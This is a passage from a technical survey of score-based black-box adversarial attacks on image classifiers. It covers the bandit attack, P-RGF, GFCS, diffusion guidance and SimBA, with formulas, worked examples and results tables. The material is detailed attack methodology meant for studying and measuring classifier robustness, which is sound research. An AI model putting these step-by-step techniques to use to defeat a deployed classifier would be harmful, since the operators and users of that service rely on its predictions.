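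Sun and colleagues' attack takes up to 20 steps. Each step draws four random directions and makes nine queries, eight to estimate the slopes and one to check the result. Including the first reading of the page, that is at most 181 queries. The number of queries per step doesn't depend on the size of the image, as Sun and colleagues stress, but the accuracy of the estimate does. Their attack measures at most 80 directions, which is very few for a full page, while the median attack on Inception v3 measured 5,775 directions.

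The pilot attack failed on all nine pages in the formal test, where success meant reducing the similarity to 0.05 or less. On a separate demonstration page, the model began repeating itself, which lengthened the output from 7,775 to 27,411 characters, and the similarity dropped to 0.057. Attempts to make the model output a chosen text also failed. In one, the output shrank from 4,182 characters to 1,151 but never included the requested phrase. Sun and colleagues had not yet compared the attack with random noise and ordinary image compression, so some of the damage may have had little to do with the estimated gradient.

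## The bandit attack of 2018, which carries gradient knowledge from step to step

The evolution-strategies attack estimates each gradient from scratch, apart from its momentum term, even though the image has barely changed since the last estimate. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues argue that such an estimate is close to the best an attacker can make without prior knowledge of the gradient. They then build an attack that uses prior knowledge.

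### The gradient estimation problem

Let g be the true gradient of the loss at an image. The gradient estimation problem is to find a vector ĝ of length 1 that maximizes

average of ĝ · g

from a limited number of queries, where the choice of each query may depend on earlier results. The average runs over the attacker's random choices. Because ĝ has length 1, the product ĝ · g is the gradient's length times the cosine of the angle between the two, so the attacker wants the highest cosine the queries can buy. It need not be high, as the experiment with partly random signs showed.

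Measuring slopes along q directions gives q linear equations. If the directions are the rows of a matrix A and the measured slopes form a list b, then Ag = b. With fewer directions than pixel values, infinitely many gradients satisfy these equations. The usual least-squares method picks the shortest of them. Up to scale, the two estimates are

- least squares: ĝ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹b
- evolution strategies: ĝ = Aᵀb

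The entries of AAᵀ are the pairwise inner products of the directions. If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, AAᵀ is the identity matrix and the formulas agree. Random directions are almost perpendicular, so the formulas nearly agree for them.

Ilyas and colleagues turn this into a theorem. With probability at least 1 − p, the inner product of the least-squares estimate with g exceeds that of the evolution-strategies estimate by at most a constant times

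√((q/d) · log³(q/p)) · ‖g‖².

The bound shrinks to zero as d grows, but it is loose at realistic sizes. For d = 300,000 and q = 100, the paper gives a bound of 1.25‖g‖², although the gap can never exceed ‖g‖². The conclusion still holds, because standard results on random matrices put the eigenvalues of AAᵀ between about 0.96 and 1.04 at these sizes. The two inner products therefore differ by only about 4%.

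Least squares is optimal in a limited sense. When there are as many directions as pixel values and the slopes have independent, normally distributed errors, no unbiased estimate has a lower variance. When there are far fewer directions, least squares has the lowest variance among estimates that reproduce every measured slope exactly. Both results assume that the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand, and an attacker who does know something can improve on least squares.

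The earlier four-pixel image has gradient (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.2). The first two directions, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), both gave a slope of 0.5, so the attacker can work out that the gradient's first and third entries add up to 0.5 and its second and fourth add up to 0. Least squares splits each sum evenly and gives (0.25, 0, 0.25, 0), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the gradient.

Suppose the attacker remembers that the gradient one step earlier was (0.3, −0.2, 0.2, 0.3). Combining the two measured sums with the differences within each pair from that earlier gradient gives (0.30, −0.25, 0.20, 0.25), with a cosine of 0.95. The earlier gradient alone would have given 0.94 without any queries.

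Sparse gradients would be another way around the limit, because compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing, can recover a signal from few measurements if most of its entries are close to zero. Ilyas and colleagues tested the gradients of Inception v3 on 5,000 ImageNet images for sparsity, writing them as pixel values, wavelets and principal components. The gradients weren't sparse enough to help in any of the three forms.

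### Two things the attacker knows in advance

A gradient prior is information about the likely gradient that the attacker has before making a query. Ilyas and colleagues use two, one from the previous steps of the attack and one from the structure of images. (A prior can also come from a second model.)

To test the first, they ran the evolution-strategies attack on 1,000 ImageNet images and computed the true gradient at every step. Successive gradients typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The gradients remained correlated even when steps had a Euclidean length of 4, a typical bound on the whole perturbation.

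An attacker who knew the last gradient exactly would thus start the next step with a cosine of 0.9. Reaching that cosine from scratch would take about 217,000 perpendicular directions. Real attackers have only a poor estimate of the last gradient. An estimate from 50 random directions has a cosine of 0.014 with the gradient it estimates, and about 0.013 with the next one. The old estimate is therefore nearly as good as one from 50 new directions, and reusing it takes no queries.

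Old estimates go stale as the gradient changes. If every step multiplies the cosine between the old and current gradients by 0.9, it falls to 0.35 after ten steps. The best weighted sum of all past estimates is then about as informative as 1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3 batches of new queries, however long the attack runs. Shorter steps raise this limit.

Cheng and colleagues reach a related conclusion for smooth functions. Suppose the attacker uses a step size of 1/(aK), where K again limits how fast the gradient can change and a is at least 1. The previous estimate then keeps at least (1 − 1/a)² of its squared cosine. This bound is 81% for a = 10 but zero for a = 1, where their analysis finds no speed-up from the old estimate. A step that long can reach the minimum along its direction, where the slope in that direction is zero. Reusing the last estimate therefore helps most when the step size is too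 small, and it makes the choice of step size less critical.

The second prior is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. Suppose the gradient over four neighbouring pixels is (−0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3). Averaging over tiles of two gives (−0.3, −0.3, 0.2, 0.2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the original and contains only two different numbers. Ilyas and colleagues averaged the gradients for 5,000 ImageNet images over square tiles and found that the results stayed fairly well aligned with the originals even when the tiles were large.

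The bandit attack uses tiles of 6 × 6 pixels, separately for each colour, which reduces the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 image to about 7,500. AutoZOOM also searches a smaller space, and here the tiles play the role of its decoder. Averaging the gradient over random groups of 36 values would give a cosine similarity of only about 0.17 with the true gradient, so tiles save queries to the extent that they give a higher similarity.

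### One round of the attack

Bandit optimization is a branch of learning theory in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and finds out only what that action cost. Here the action is a guess at the direction in which L falls fastest, and its cost is the slope of L along that guess. The attacker keeps the current guess in a latent vector v, which has one entry per tile and starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

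1. Draw a random direction u and form two guesses, v + δu and v − δu.
2. Enlarge both guesses to full image size, add a small multiple c of each to the current image, and query the two results. Call the losses L₁ and L₂.
3. Compute Δ = u · (L₂ − L₁)/(cδ) and use it to update v.
4. Move the image a short distance along the new v, and project it back within the perturbation bound.

The bandit attack updates the image after every two queries, while the evolution-strategies attack in the same tests made 100 queries per step under the ℓ∞ bound and ten under the ℓ2 bound. Strictly speaking, the bandit attack needs a third query per round to check whether the label has changed. If the query count omits these checks, the attack's actual total would be 50% higher.

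As an example of one round, take the four values with gradient (−0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3), tied in two tiles, and a starting loss of 0.300. After earlier rounds, v = (0.2, 0.1), whose second entry has the wrong sign. Let u = (0.5, −0.5), δ = 1 and c = 0.1.

| Guess | Change to the four values | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| v + u = (0.7, −0.4) | (0.07, 0.07, −0.04, −0.04) | 0.242 |
| v − u = (−0.3, 0.6) | (−0.03, −0.03, 0.06, 0.06) | 0.342 |

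The first guess lowers the loss and the second raises it, so v should move toward u. The formula gives Δ = u · (0.342 − 0.242)/0.1 = (0.5, −0.5).

Under an ℓ2 bound, the update is addition, v ← v + ηΔ. With η = 0.4, the new vector is (0.4, −0.1), and both signs are correct. The attack then moves the image a fixed distance along the enlarged vector. A step of length 0.1 adds about 0.069 to the first two values and subtracts about 0.017 from the last two, which lowers the loss to 0.252. The same step along the old v would have lowered it only to 0.275.

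Under an ℓ∞ bound, every entry of v must stay between −1 and 1. The attack rescales each entry to p = (v + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1, and applies an exponentiated-gradient update:

new p = p·e^(ηΔ) / (p·e^(ηΔ) + (1 − p)·e^(−ηΔ)).

It then converts p back with v = 2p − 1. In the example, p goes from (0.60, 0.55) to about (0.69, 0.45), and v becomes (0.38, −0.10). Addition would give almost the same result, but the two rules differ near the limits. With ηΔ = 0.2, an entry of 0.9 would reach 1.1 by addition but reaches only 0.93 here. The image step uses only the signs of v. With a step size of 0.01, the first two image values rise by that amount and the last two fall by it. The loss drops to 0.290, as it would with the exact gradient, compared with 0.298 for the old signs.

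Ilyas and colleagues describe the attack as raising cross-entropy, but the formula for Δ in their pseudocode has the wrong sign for that. The sign is correct for a loss that the attacker lowers, as here.

The method is less unusual than the bandit framework makes it sound. When the loss is linear, v cancels out of L₂ − L₁, and Δ is an ordinary random-direction estimate of the downhill direction. The latent vector v is a running total of these estimates, much like momentum. It averages out noise before the image moves, so random movement uses up less of the perturbation bound. The exponentiated update would not change the image's path here, because it gives v the same signs as addition does. On a curved loss, v also affects where the queries are made, since they lie around a point slightly ahead of the image. Keeping v between −1 and 1 stops that point from drifting too far away.

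### Results on Inception v3

Ilyas and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 random ImageNet images, with up to 10,000 queries per image, and chose each attack's settings by grid search. For each norm, the middle column gives the mean number of queries over the images on which the attack succeeded, and the last column gives the mean over the images on which evolution strategies also succeeded.

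| Attack | ℓ∞ failure rate | ℓ∞ mean queries | ℓ∞, shared images | ℓ2 failure rate | ℓ2 mean queries | ℓ2, shared images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| Bandit, time prior | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| Bandit, time and tile priors | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

For ℓ∞ attacks, the two priors together cut the failure rate from 22.2% to 4.6% and the mean number of queries from 1,735 to 1,117. The drop in queries understates the gain, because the bandit attack's mean includes hard images on which evolution strategies ran out of queries. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the mean over all images falls from about 3,570 to 1,530.

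On the shared images, adding the time prior reduces the number of queries by 30%, but the same effect makes it seem to raise the mean slightly, from 1,735 to 1,781. The time prior also accounts for 10.6 of the 17.6 percentage points by which the ℓ∞ failure rate falls, and tiles account for the other 7.0. For ℓ2 attacks, tiles contribute more, lowering the failure rate by 14.9 points compared with 4.0 for the time prior.

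This split is only approximate. No run used tiles alone, so the table can't show how much they would help without the time prior. The time-prior version also differs from evolution strategies in the number of queries per step. The settings listed for evolution strategies don't include momentum, which the original attack used, so adding it might achieve part of the gain credited to the time prior.

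The paper's text reports larger improvements than its table. It describes the full attack as six times less prone to failure for ℓ∞ and three times for ℓ2, but the table gives ratios of 4.8 and 2.2. For ℓ2, the text also describes the attack as five times as query-efficient on the shared images, while the table gives a ratio of 2.9.

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked two other ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16, with the settings they had tuned on Inception v3. Mean queries fell by about half on both classifiers under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 bounds. The ℓ∞ failure rate fell from 10.4% to 3.4% on ResNet-50, but only from 10.5% to 8.4% on VGG16. The ℓ2 failure rate hardly changed on ResNet-50 and rose from 11.6% to 17.2% on VGG16. New settings might fix that, but tuning them on the target would take extra queries.

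### Reusing old queries

A latent vector compresses all past queries into one guess, whereas ZoAR, a method from Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), keeps the most recent queries themselves. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* shows that the random-direction estimate is a one-step case of policy optimization, a family of reinforcement learning methods. ZoAR borrows two techniques from that field.

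The first technique is to reuse queries. ZoAR stores the directions and losses from the last N iterations and computes each gradient estimate from all of them. Using more queries reduces the noise, but the old losses were measured around earlier images. Qiu and colleagues prove that on average the estimate equals the mean of the last N smoothed gradients, so it lags behind the current smoothed gradient. The lag grows with N and with the step size, which limits how much history is useful.

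ZoAR's second technique is to subtract the average loss of the stored queries from each loss, whereas a one-sided difference subtracts the loss at the current image. Suppose the current image has a loss of 0.30 and two noisy copies have losses of 0.52 and 0.48. Subtracting 0.30 gives the two random directions weights of 0.22 and 0.18, which are both large and positive even though the copies' losses are close. If the stored queries have an average loss of 0.50, subtracting that instead removes the common offset and gives weights of 0.02 and −0.02.

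Qiu and colleagues tested this with two optimizers. ZO-AdaMM is Adam with estimated gradients. R-AdaZO, from *Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease* (2025), sets its step sizes using the square of the running average of those gradients, whereas Adam uses the running average of their squares. The table gives the number of iterations before the first successful attack, averaged over five runs.

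| Gradient estimate | ZO-AdaMM | R-AdaZO |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided differences | 6,530 | 2,330 |
| Average of the last six such estimates | 3,690 | 2,330 |
| Average loss subtracted, no reuse | 3,260 | 1,240 |
| Average loss subtracted, with reuse (ZoAR) | 1,100 | 856 |

These results are weak evidence about attacks on large classifiers. The target is a two-layer network that classifies MNIST digits, and the table reports iterations instead of queries. Each ZoAR iteration makes two queries, so 856 iterations take about 1,700 queries. One-sided differences need an extra query at the current image, so the saving in queries is somewhat larger than the saving in iterations. The test doesn't include the evolution-strategies or bandit attack. ZoAR's advantage over them would probably be smaller, because their antithetic pairs also remove the common offset.

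The baseline results also vary from test to test. In a similar test on one MNIST image, *Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease* reports about 15,500 iterations for ZO-AdaMM, more than twice the figure above, and 2,900 for R-AdaZO.

ZoVH, the curvature method from *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, both subtracts the average loss and reuses earlier queries. Its attack test again uses a two-layer MNIST network and counts iterations of three queries each. ZoAR needed 538 iterations and ZoVH without reuse needed 536. ZoVH with queries from four iterations needed 403, so combining curvature with reuse took about a quarter fewer iterations than ZoAR. In the paper's separate comparison of the two techniques on artificial test functions, subtracting the average loss gives most of the gain and reuse adds a smaller amount.

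Reusing queries can also make results worse. When ZoVH fine-tuned a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, reuse lowered average accuracy over five tasks from 72.3% to 70.3%. The paper attributes such losses to stale queries, whose error matters more as the search nears its goal, and suggests using fewer past queries toward the end. An attack that stops at the first wrong label may be less affected.

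*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) does count queries. It fits a Gaussian process, a probability model of the whole loss function, to the results of all queries so far. The model estimates the gradient at the current image and how uncertain each part of that estimate is. GRAPE makes five queries where they should reduce that uncertainty most, then takes up to 30 steps, each in the direction where the loss, if it falls, is expected to fall most. It queries the image after every step and adds the result to the model.

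GRAPE needed a mean of 216 queries on MNIST and 341 on CIFAR-10, compared with 719 and 1,123 for the best of its competitors. It was tested only against random search and other methods that fit a Gaussian process, so the results don't show whether it beats the bandit attack. The CIFAR-10 bound of 0.2 is more than six times the 8/255 that Bhagoji and colleagues used, which makes the task much easier. The method would be hard to scale up because it has to solve a system of equations with one unknown for each past query, which becomes slow when an attack on a large image takes thousands of queries.

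## Attacks guided by a second model's gradients, from P-RGF to GFCS

The bandit attack learns about the gradient at each new image entirely from queries. An attacker who has a surrogate model can also use the surrogate's gradient at that image, which can be computed without querying the target. The surrogate and the target are different networks, so their gradients are far from parallel, but even a small cosine similarity between them makes the surrogate's gradient very useful.

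### What a cosine of 0.05 is worth

Suppose the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.05 with the target's gradient on an Inception v3 image, an angle of about 87 degrees. A gradient estimate from q random directions has an average squared cosine of q/d with the target's gradient, so matching the surrogate takes about 0.05² × 268,203 ≈ 670 directions. That requires 671 queries with one-sided differences or 1,340 with antithetic pairs, and the attacker would need that many again at every step.

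A cosine similarity this small is easy to underrate. A referee for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2019), reviewing an attack of this kind called P-RGF, objected that the average cosine similarity was too low to seem very useful.

A surrogate tends to repeat its errors from step to step, whereas the errors of new random directions partly cancel. An attacker who follows the surrogate without checking the target may therefore end up with an image that fools only the surrogate. Pure transfer attacks, which build the whole adversarial image on the surrogate, cannot correct this, but score-based attacks can because a query to the target shows whether a step has helped.

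### How P-RGF mixes the surrogate with random directions

P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free) comes from Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*. Let v be the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and let α be its cosine with the target's gradient g. If α is negative, the attacker uses −v instead. P-RGF draws each direction as

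u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r,

where r is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to v, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 every direction is v itself, and with λ = 0 the surrogate plays no part. The attacker then estimates the gradient from q such directions in the usual way, with one-sided differences.

To see what λ does, take a gradient of length 1. The slope along u is √λ · α + √(1 − λ) · (r · g). Multiplying by u and averaging over r removes the cross terms, because r is as likely to point one way as the other. This leaves

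average of ĝ = λα · v + (1 − λ)/(d − 1) · g⊥,

where g⊥ is the part of the gradient perpendicular to v. With λ = 1/d, both parts of the gradient are scaled by 1/d and the estimate points the right way on average. A larger λ deliberately exaggerates the part along v. This is worthwhile when v is much better than a random direction, because it reduces the noise by more than it distorts the average.

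Cheng, Dong and colleagues choose λ to minimize the average squared error after the best possible rescaling of the estimate, since PGD ignores its length. The answer depends only on α, q and d:

λ* = (1 − α²)(α²(d + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²dq − α⁴d(d + 2q − 2) − 1).

This holds when α² lies between 1/(d + 2q − 2) and (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2). λ* is 0 below that range and 1 above it. For an Inception v3 image and the paper's q of 50, the limits correspond to cosines of 0.0019 and 0.019. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.05 is well above the upper limit, so P-RGF uses the surrogate's gradient as its estimate and skips the 50 queries.

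Mixing matters only for weaker surrogates. For a cosine of 0.015, the formula gives λ* ≈ 0.025, and the options compare as follows.

| Estimate, with q = 50 and d = 268,203 | Cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|
| Random directions only | 0.0137 |
| Surrogate only | 0.0150 |
| P-RGF with λ* | 0.0163 |
| Slope along v measured separately, plus 50 perpendicular random directions | 0.0203 |

The last row comes from Pythagoras' theorem, as √(0.015² + 50/268,203), not from P-RGF. P-RGF falls short of this value because every direction u contains the same share of v, which adds the same amount to every slope. That amount then multiplies the random parts r, although it contains no information about them. So λ* is the best weight for this way of averaging, but there are better ways to combine the same information.

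### Estimating the surrogate's alignment

The attacker doesn't know α, but can estimate it from a few queries. The slope along v equals α times the gradient's length, ‖g‖, and one extra query measures that slope. To estimate ‖g‖, Cheng, Dong and colleagues use the fact that the squared slope along a random direction of length 1 averages ‖g‖²/d. They measure the slopes along ten random directions, average their squares, multiply by d and take the square root.

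If the ten slopes have a root mean square of 0.001, the gradient's length is about √268,203 × 0.001 ≈ 0.518. If the slope along v is 0.026, then α ≈ 0.026/0.518 ≈ 0.05. Ten slopes give the length to within about 22%, which is accurate enough to choose λ. The attack repeats the measurement only every ten steps because the length changes slowly.

### Results of P-RGF

Cheng, Dong and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a limit of 10,000 queries. ResNet-152, a large public ImageNet classifier, was the surrogate throughout. The ℓ2 bound was √(0.001d), which is 16.4 for Inception v3 and 12.3 for the other two targets. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries per successful attack.

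| Attack | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | 95.5%, 1,718 | 98.7%, 1,081 | 98.4%, 969 |
| Bandit, time and tile priors | 97.2%, 874 | 94.9%, 278 | 96.8%, 512 |
| Random directions | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 673 |
| P-RGF | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 331 | 99.6%, 265 |
| Random directions, tiles | 99.1%, 910 | 100%, 372 | 99.7%, 429 |
| P-RGF, tiles | 99.1%, 649 | 99.8%, 250 | 99.6%, 232 |

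The surrogate cuts the mean number of queries by 43% on Inception v3 and by 61% on ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family of networks as the surrogate. When the attack also uses tiles, the surrogate's savings fall to 29% and 46%, so the two priors overlap, but using both is still better than using either alone.

Adapting λ during the attack also reduces the number of queries. The attack on Inception v3 took 745 queries with an adaptive λ and 1,021 with λ fixed at 0.05. The surrogate's gradient was most useful at the start and became less useful as the image changed, and a fixed λ can't adjust for this. With a fixed λ below 1, the attack also has to make all 50 queries at every step, even when the surrogate's gradient alone would be enough.

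The biggest gain came against a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it. Random directions without tiles succeeded on 19.5% of images and P-RGF on 60.4%, probably because the defence adds noise to every score the attacker measures but can't add any to the surrogate's gradient. Against a defence that removes noise from the image first, the surrogate made almost no difference (50.3% and 51.4%).

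### What other attacks take from a surrogate

*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) keeps the bandit attack's running guess at the gradient but replaces its random search directions with surrogate gradients. At each step, the attack picks one of several surrogates at random and tests its gradient as a direction. Gradients from different networks are nearly perpendicular, so each additional surrogate covers more of the target's gradient. To get more variety from a few surrogates, the attack also switches off random parts of the surrogate (dropout) before computing each gradient. On Inception v3 with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, the mean number of queries fell from 887 for the bandit attack to 462, and the failure rate fell from 4.2% to 1.1%.

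All these attacks use the gradient of the surrogate's loss. Output-diversified sampling, introduced by Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, instead uses the gradient of a weighted sum of the surrogate's logits, with a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class. For the cat picture, the weights might be 0.8 for cat, −0.5 for dog and 0.1 for fox. Moving the image along this gradient changes the surrogate's scores a great deal, and usually the target's too. With VGG19 as surrogate and ResNet-50 as target, the target's outputs for two such samples differed by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.07 for two samples of random noise. The effect disappeared when the surrogate was an untrained network, so it depends on what the surrogate has learned.

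They then estimated gradients using these directions instead of random ones, and compared the result with P-RGF on 300 images. In targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, the success rate was 25.0% with random directions, 65.3% with P-RGF and 92.0% with output-diversified directions.

TREMBA, the attack by Huang and Zhang, uses surrogates only to train its decoder before the attack begins. The trained decoder gives the attack a small space to search, but the attack doesn't compute new surrogate gradients as the image changes.

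LeBA, from *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020), also improves the surrogate during the attack. Its basic attack changes pixels one at a time, choosing those where the surrogate's gradient is large, and occasionally tries a step along a smoothed surrogate gradient. LeBA then trains the surrogate on the scores the target returns, so that the surrogate's scores and gradients come closer to the target's.

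### GFCS: the surrogate's gradient first

Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, argue that earlier attacks trusted the surrogate too little. Their own attack, GFCS (gradient first, coimage second), estimates neither the target's gradient nor the surrogate's alignment. For an untargeted attack, it works as follows:

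1. Find the target's two highest-scoring classes, say cat and dog. Compute the gradient of the gap between the same two classes on a surrogate, and scale it to length 1.
2. Move the image a fixed distance in the direction that narrows the surrogate's gap, project it back within the bound, and query the target. Keep the step if the target's own gap has narrowed. Otherwise try the opposite direction.
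3. If neither works, go through the other surrogates in random order.
4. If no surrogate's gradient works, draw output-diversified directions from randomly chosen surrogates until one of them narrows the gap. Then go back to step 1.

A step that works at the first attempt costs one query, whereas P-RGF may spend 50 on a single estimate.

The "coimage" in the name is the space of all weighted sums of the surrogate's class-score gradients. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 such gradients, so this space has at most 1,000 dimensions, compared with 268,203 for the full input space. Suppose the coimage contains 10% of the squared length of the target's gradient. A random direction within it then has a typical cosine of about √(0.1/1,000) = 0.01 with that gradient, roughly five times that of a random direction in the full space. The fallback directions are therefore much better than noise, but a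 surrogate loss gradient with a cosine of 0.05 would be five times better again.

Lord and colleagues attacked 2,000 images per target, using the ℓ2 bound and query budget from the P-RGF paper and ResNet-152 as the only surrogate. The table gives median queries and success rates.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | 128 (99.95%) | 62 (100%) | 282 (99.25%) |
| Random directions replaced by output-diversified ones | 44 (99.95%) | 33 (100%) | 77 (99.95%) |
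| LeBA | 8 (100%) | – | 27 (99.45%) |
| GFCS | 6 (99.90%) | 4 (99.85%) | 18 (98.60%) |
| GFCS without fallback directions | – (58.55%) | – (75.90%) | – (38.25%) |

GFCS's medians of 6, 4 and 18 queries are very low, but part of its lead over P-RGF comes from the choice of settings. It also doesn't have the best success rate, failing on 1.4% of images on Inception v3, compared with 0.05% for output-diversified gradient estimation. LeBA first trained its surrogate by attacking 1,000 other images, and its medians don't include those queries.

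The last row shows how much GFCS depends on its fallback. Without it, the single-surrogate attack stops as soon as the surrogate's gradient fails in both directions, and it succeeds on only 38.25% of Inception v3 images. This implies that about 62% of those images need the fallback at least once, which is hard to reconcile with Lord and colleagues' statement that the attack seldom reaches it. Their statement fits the test with four smaller surrogates better. In that test, the version without the fallback succeeded on 80.2% of Inception v3 images and on more than 96% for the other two targets, and the full attack's median query count on Inception v3 fell to 9. When an image needs the fallback, the attack typically uses about ten times as many queries on the fallback as on surrogate gradients.

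Lord and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could prepare good directions in advance. They collected gradients on a sample of images, computed their principal components and tried these one by one on new images. The components worked about as well as cosine waves, which need no surrogate, and far worse than GFCS. A surrogate is evidently useful because the attacker can compute its gradient afresh at each image the attack reaches.

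### When the surrogate doesn't match the target

All the GFCS tests pair networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs and the same 1,000 classes. Someone attacking a private service may know neither the classes nor the training images. The query counts also leave out the work of training a surrogate, which is unnecessary if a suitable public model exists but may be large otherwise. Lord and colleagues take no side on whether such an attacker is realistic, calling it "a controversial question, and one we are agnostic to". They are interested in the attack as evidence that different architectures learn very similar functions.

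The wider literature has the same gap. In the survey by Suya and colleagues, almost every score-based attack that uses a surrogate assumes the surrogate's training data come from the same distribution as the target's. They found no score-based attack designed for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although they consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice.

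The Subspace Attack paper includes a partial test in which Yan and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with surrogates trained on different sets of images, under an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. The bandit attack, which uses no surrogate, needed a mean of 713 queries and failed on 1.2% of images.

| Images used to train the surrogates | Mean queries, no dropout | Failure rate, no dropout | Mean queries, dropout | Failure rate, dropout |
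|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own 50,000 | 59 | 1.4% | 111 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 others | 239 | 3.2% | 212 | 0.3% |
| 2,000 others | 519 | 9.6% | 392 | 0.3% |

Without dropout, training the surrogate on 2,000 other images instead of the target's own training images multiplies the mean by almost nine. With dropout, these poor surrogates still beat the bandit attack on both measures. The test changes both the number of images and their overlap with the target's training set, so it can't separate the two effects. The mismatch is also mild, because the other images show the same ten classes. The 2,000 images come from a separate collection called CIFAR-10.1, and the set of 10,000 adds 8,000 of CIFAR-10's test images.

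The ImageNet surrogates in the same paper were trained on 75,000 images that the target had not seen. If the attacker had to label these by querying the target, the 75,000 queries would cost about $113 at Google's 2019 price. The surrogates saved 425 queries per image compared with the bandit attack on Inception v3, so the attacker would need to alter about 180 images to save as many queries as the labeling used.

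Different architectures seem to be less of an obstacle. Yan and colleagues also used ordinary ResNets as surrogates to attack PNAS-Net, an ImageNet classifier designed by automated search. The mean number of queries fell from 1,437 to 680, and the failure rate fell from 12.1% to 4.2%. In the GFCS results, the ResNet-152 surrogate works best on ResNet-50 and worst on Inception v3, but Inception v3 also takes larger images, so architecture may not be the only reason.

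In the hardest class mismatch tested here, Tashiro and colleagues trained five small surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes, none of which occurred in the images they attacked. They used the surrogates' output-diversified directions in a label-only attack, which starts from a wrongly labelled image and shrinks the perturbation. After 10,000 queries, the median ℓ2 distance in untargeted attacks was 4.30 with random directions, 0.98 with the mismatched surrogates and 0.57 with surrogates trained on all of ImageNet. In targeted attacks, the median distances were 27.05, 8.39 and 3.76.

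Most of the benefit therefore survived, at least in a label-only attack. GFCS would probably lose more, because it needs the gradient of the difference between two class scores. If the surrogate wasn't trained to recognize cats or dogs, it has no scores for those classes, and GFCS can use only its fallback directions.

### Guidance from a diffusion model

An image generator can supply prior knowledge in place of a surrogate classifier. Chen, Cheng and colleagues added two kinds of guidance to their 2026 search of Stable Diffusion's latents. Both steer the denoising steps between rounds of queries.

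The first, adaptive-target guidance, makes one extra query per step to find the target's current runner-up class. It then pushes the denoising toward that class, using the difference between the diffusion model's predictions with and without the class name as a prompt. The second, target-search guidance, keeps the original prompt but searches for a small change to its numerical encoding that lowers the target's confidence. This takes up to 61 extra queries per step.

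The table gives results for the best of the six search methods, averaged over eleven ImageNet classifiers. FID measures how much a set of images differs statistically from a reference set, so lower is better. The unaltered images score 57.8.

| Guidance | Queries per image | Accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| Runner-up class, weight 1.5 | 365 | 14.6% | 62.8 |
| Runner-up class, weight 2.5 | 365 | 11.7% | 67.5 |
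| Searched prompt | 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 |
| None | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| Runner-up class, weight 2.5 | 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |

Guidance toward the runner-up class takes five extra queries and helps about as much as doubling the number of queries, but it adds visible traces of that class to the image, which raises the FID. Searching for a prompt leaves the image quality almost unchanged. With this search method, though, the extra queries would have been better used on the latent, since the unguided attack leaves only 12.1% accuracy with 720 queries. For three of the other five methods, the prompt search was the better use of the extra queries.

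Chen, Cheng and colleagues compare these figures with diffusion attacks that rely on surrogates and make no queries. The strongest of those left 17.7% accuracy with an FID of 72.0. An attack that reads hundreds of scores from the target should do better than one that reads none. A comparison with GFCS or another attack that uses both a surrogate and queries would be more informative, but the paper doesn't include one. Guidance toward the runner-up class also still requires the attacker to know the names of the target's classes.

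On ImageNet, guidance helps the query-based search but can't replace it. ResNet-50's accuracy was 20.8% after an attack with the search alone, 85.2% with runner-up guidance alone, and 14.2% with both.

The paper also includes a toy experiment in which points on a plane, drawn from three bell-shaped clusters, stand in for images and the target is a small network. Over 100 points, the unguided search fooled the target 10% of the time, a transfer attack 29%, prompt search 49% and runner-up guidance 100%. The experiment was designed to show how each denoising step pulls a point back toward its original cluster and how guidance counteracts that pull. Its percentages don't carry over to photographs, where the unguided search accounts for most of the success.

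## SimBA, which tests one direction at a time

The GFCS practice of testing a step and then its opposite comes from SimBA (short for simple black-box attack), which Guo and colleagues published in 2019. SimBA works through a fixed list of directions without using a surrogate or estimating a gradient. Its code is fewer than 20 lines long.

The directions come from an orthonormal basis, which means that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. In an untargeted attack, each round goes as follows:

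1. Draw a random direction q that the attack hasn't used yet.
2. Add εq to the image and query the target. If the true class's score falls, keep the change.
3. If it doesn't fall, subtract εq from the image instead and query again. Keep this change if the score falls.
4. If neither change lowers the score, leave the image as it was and go on to the next direction.

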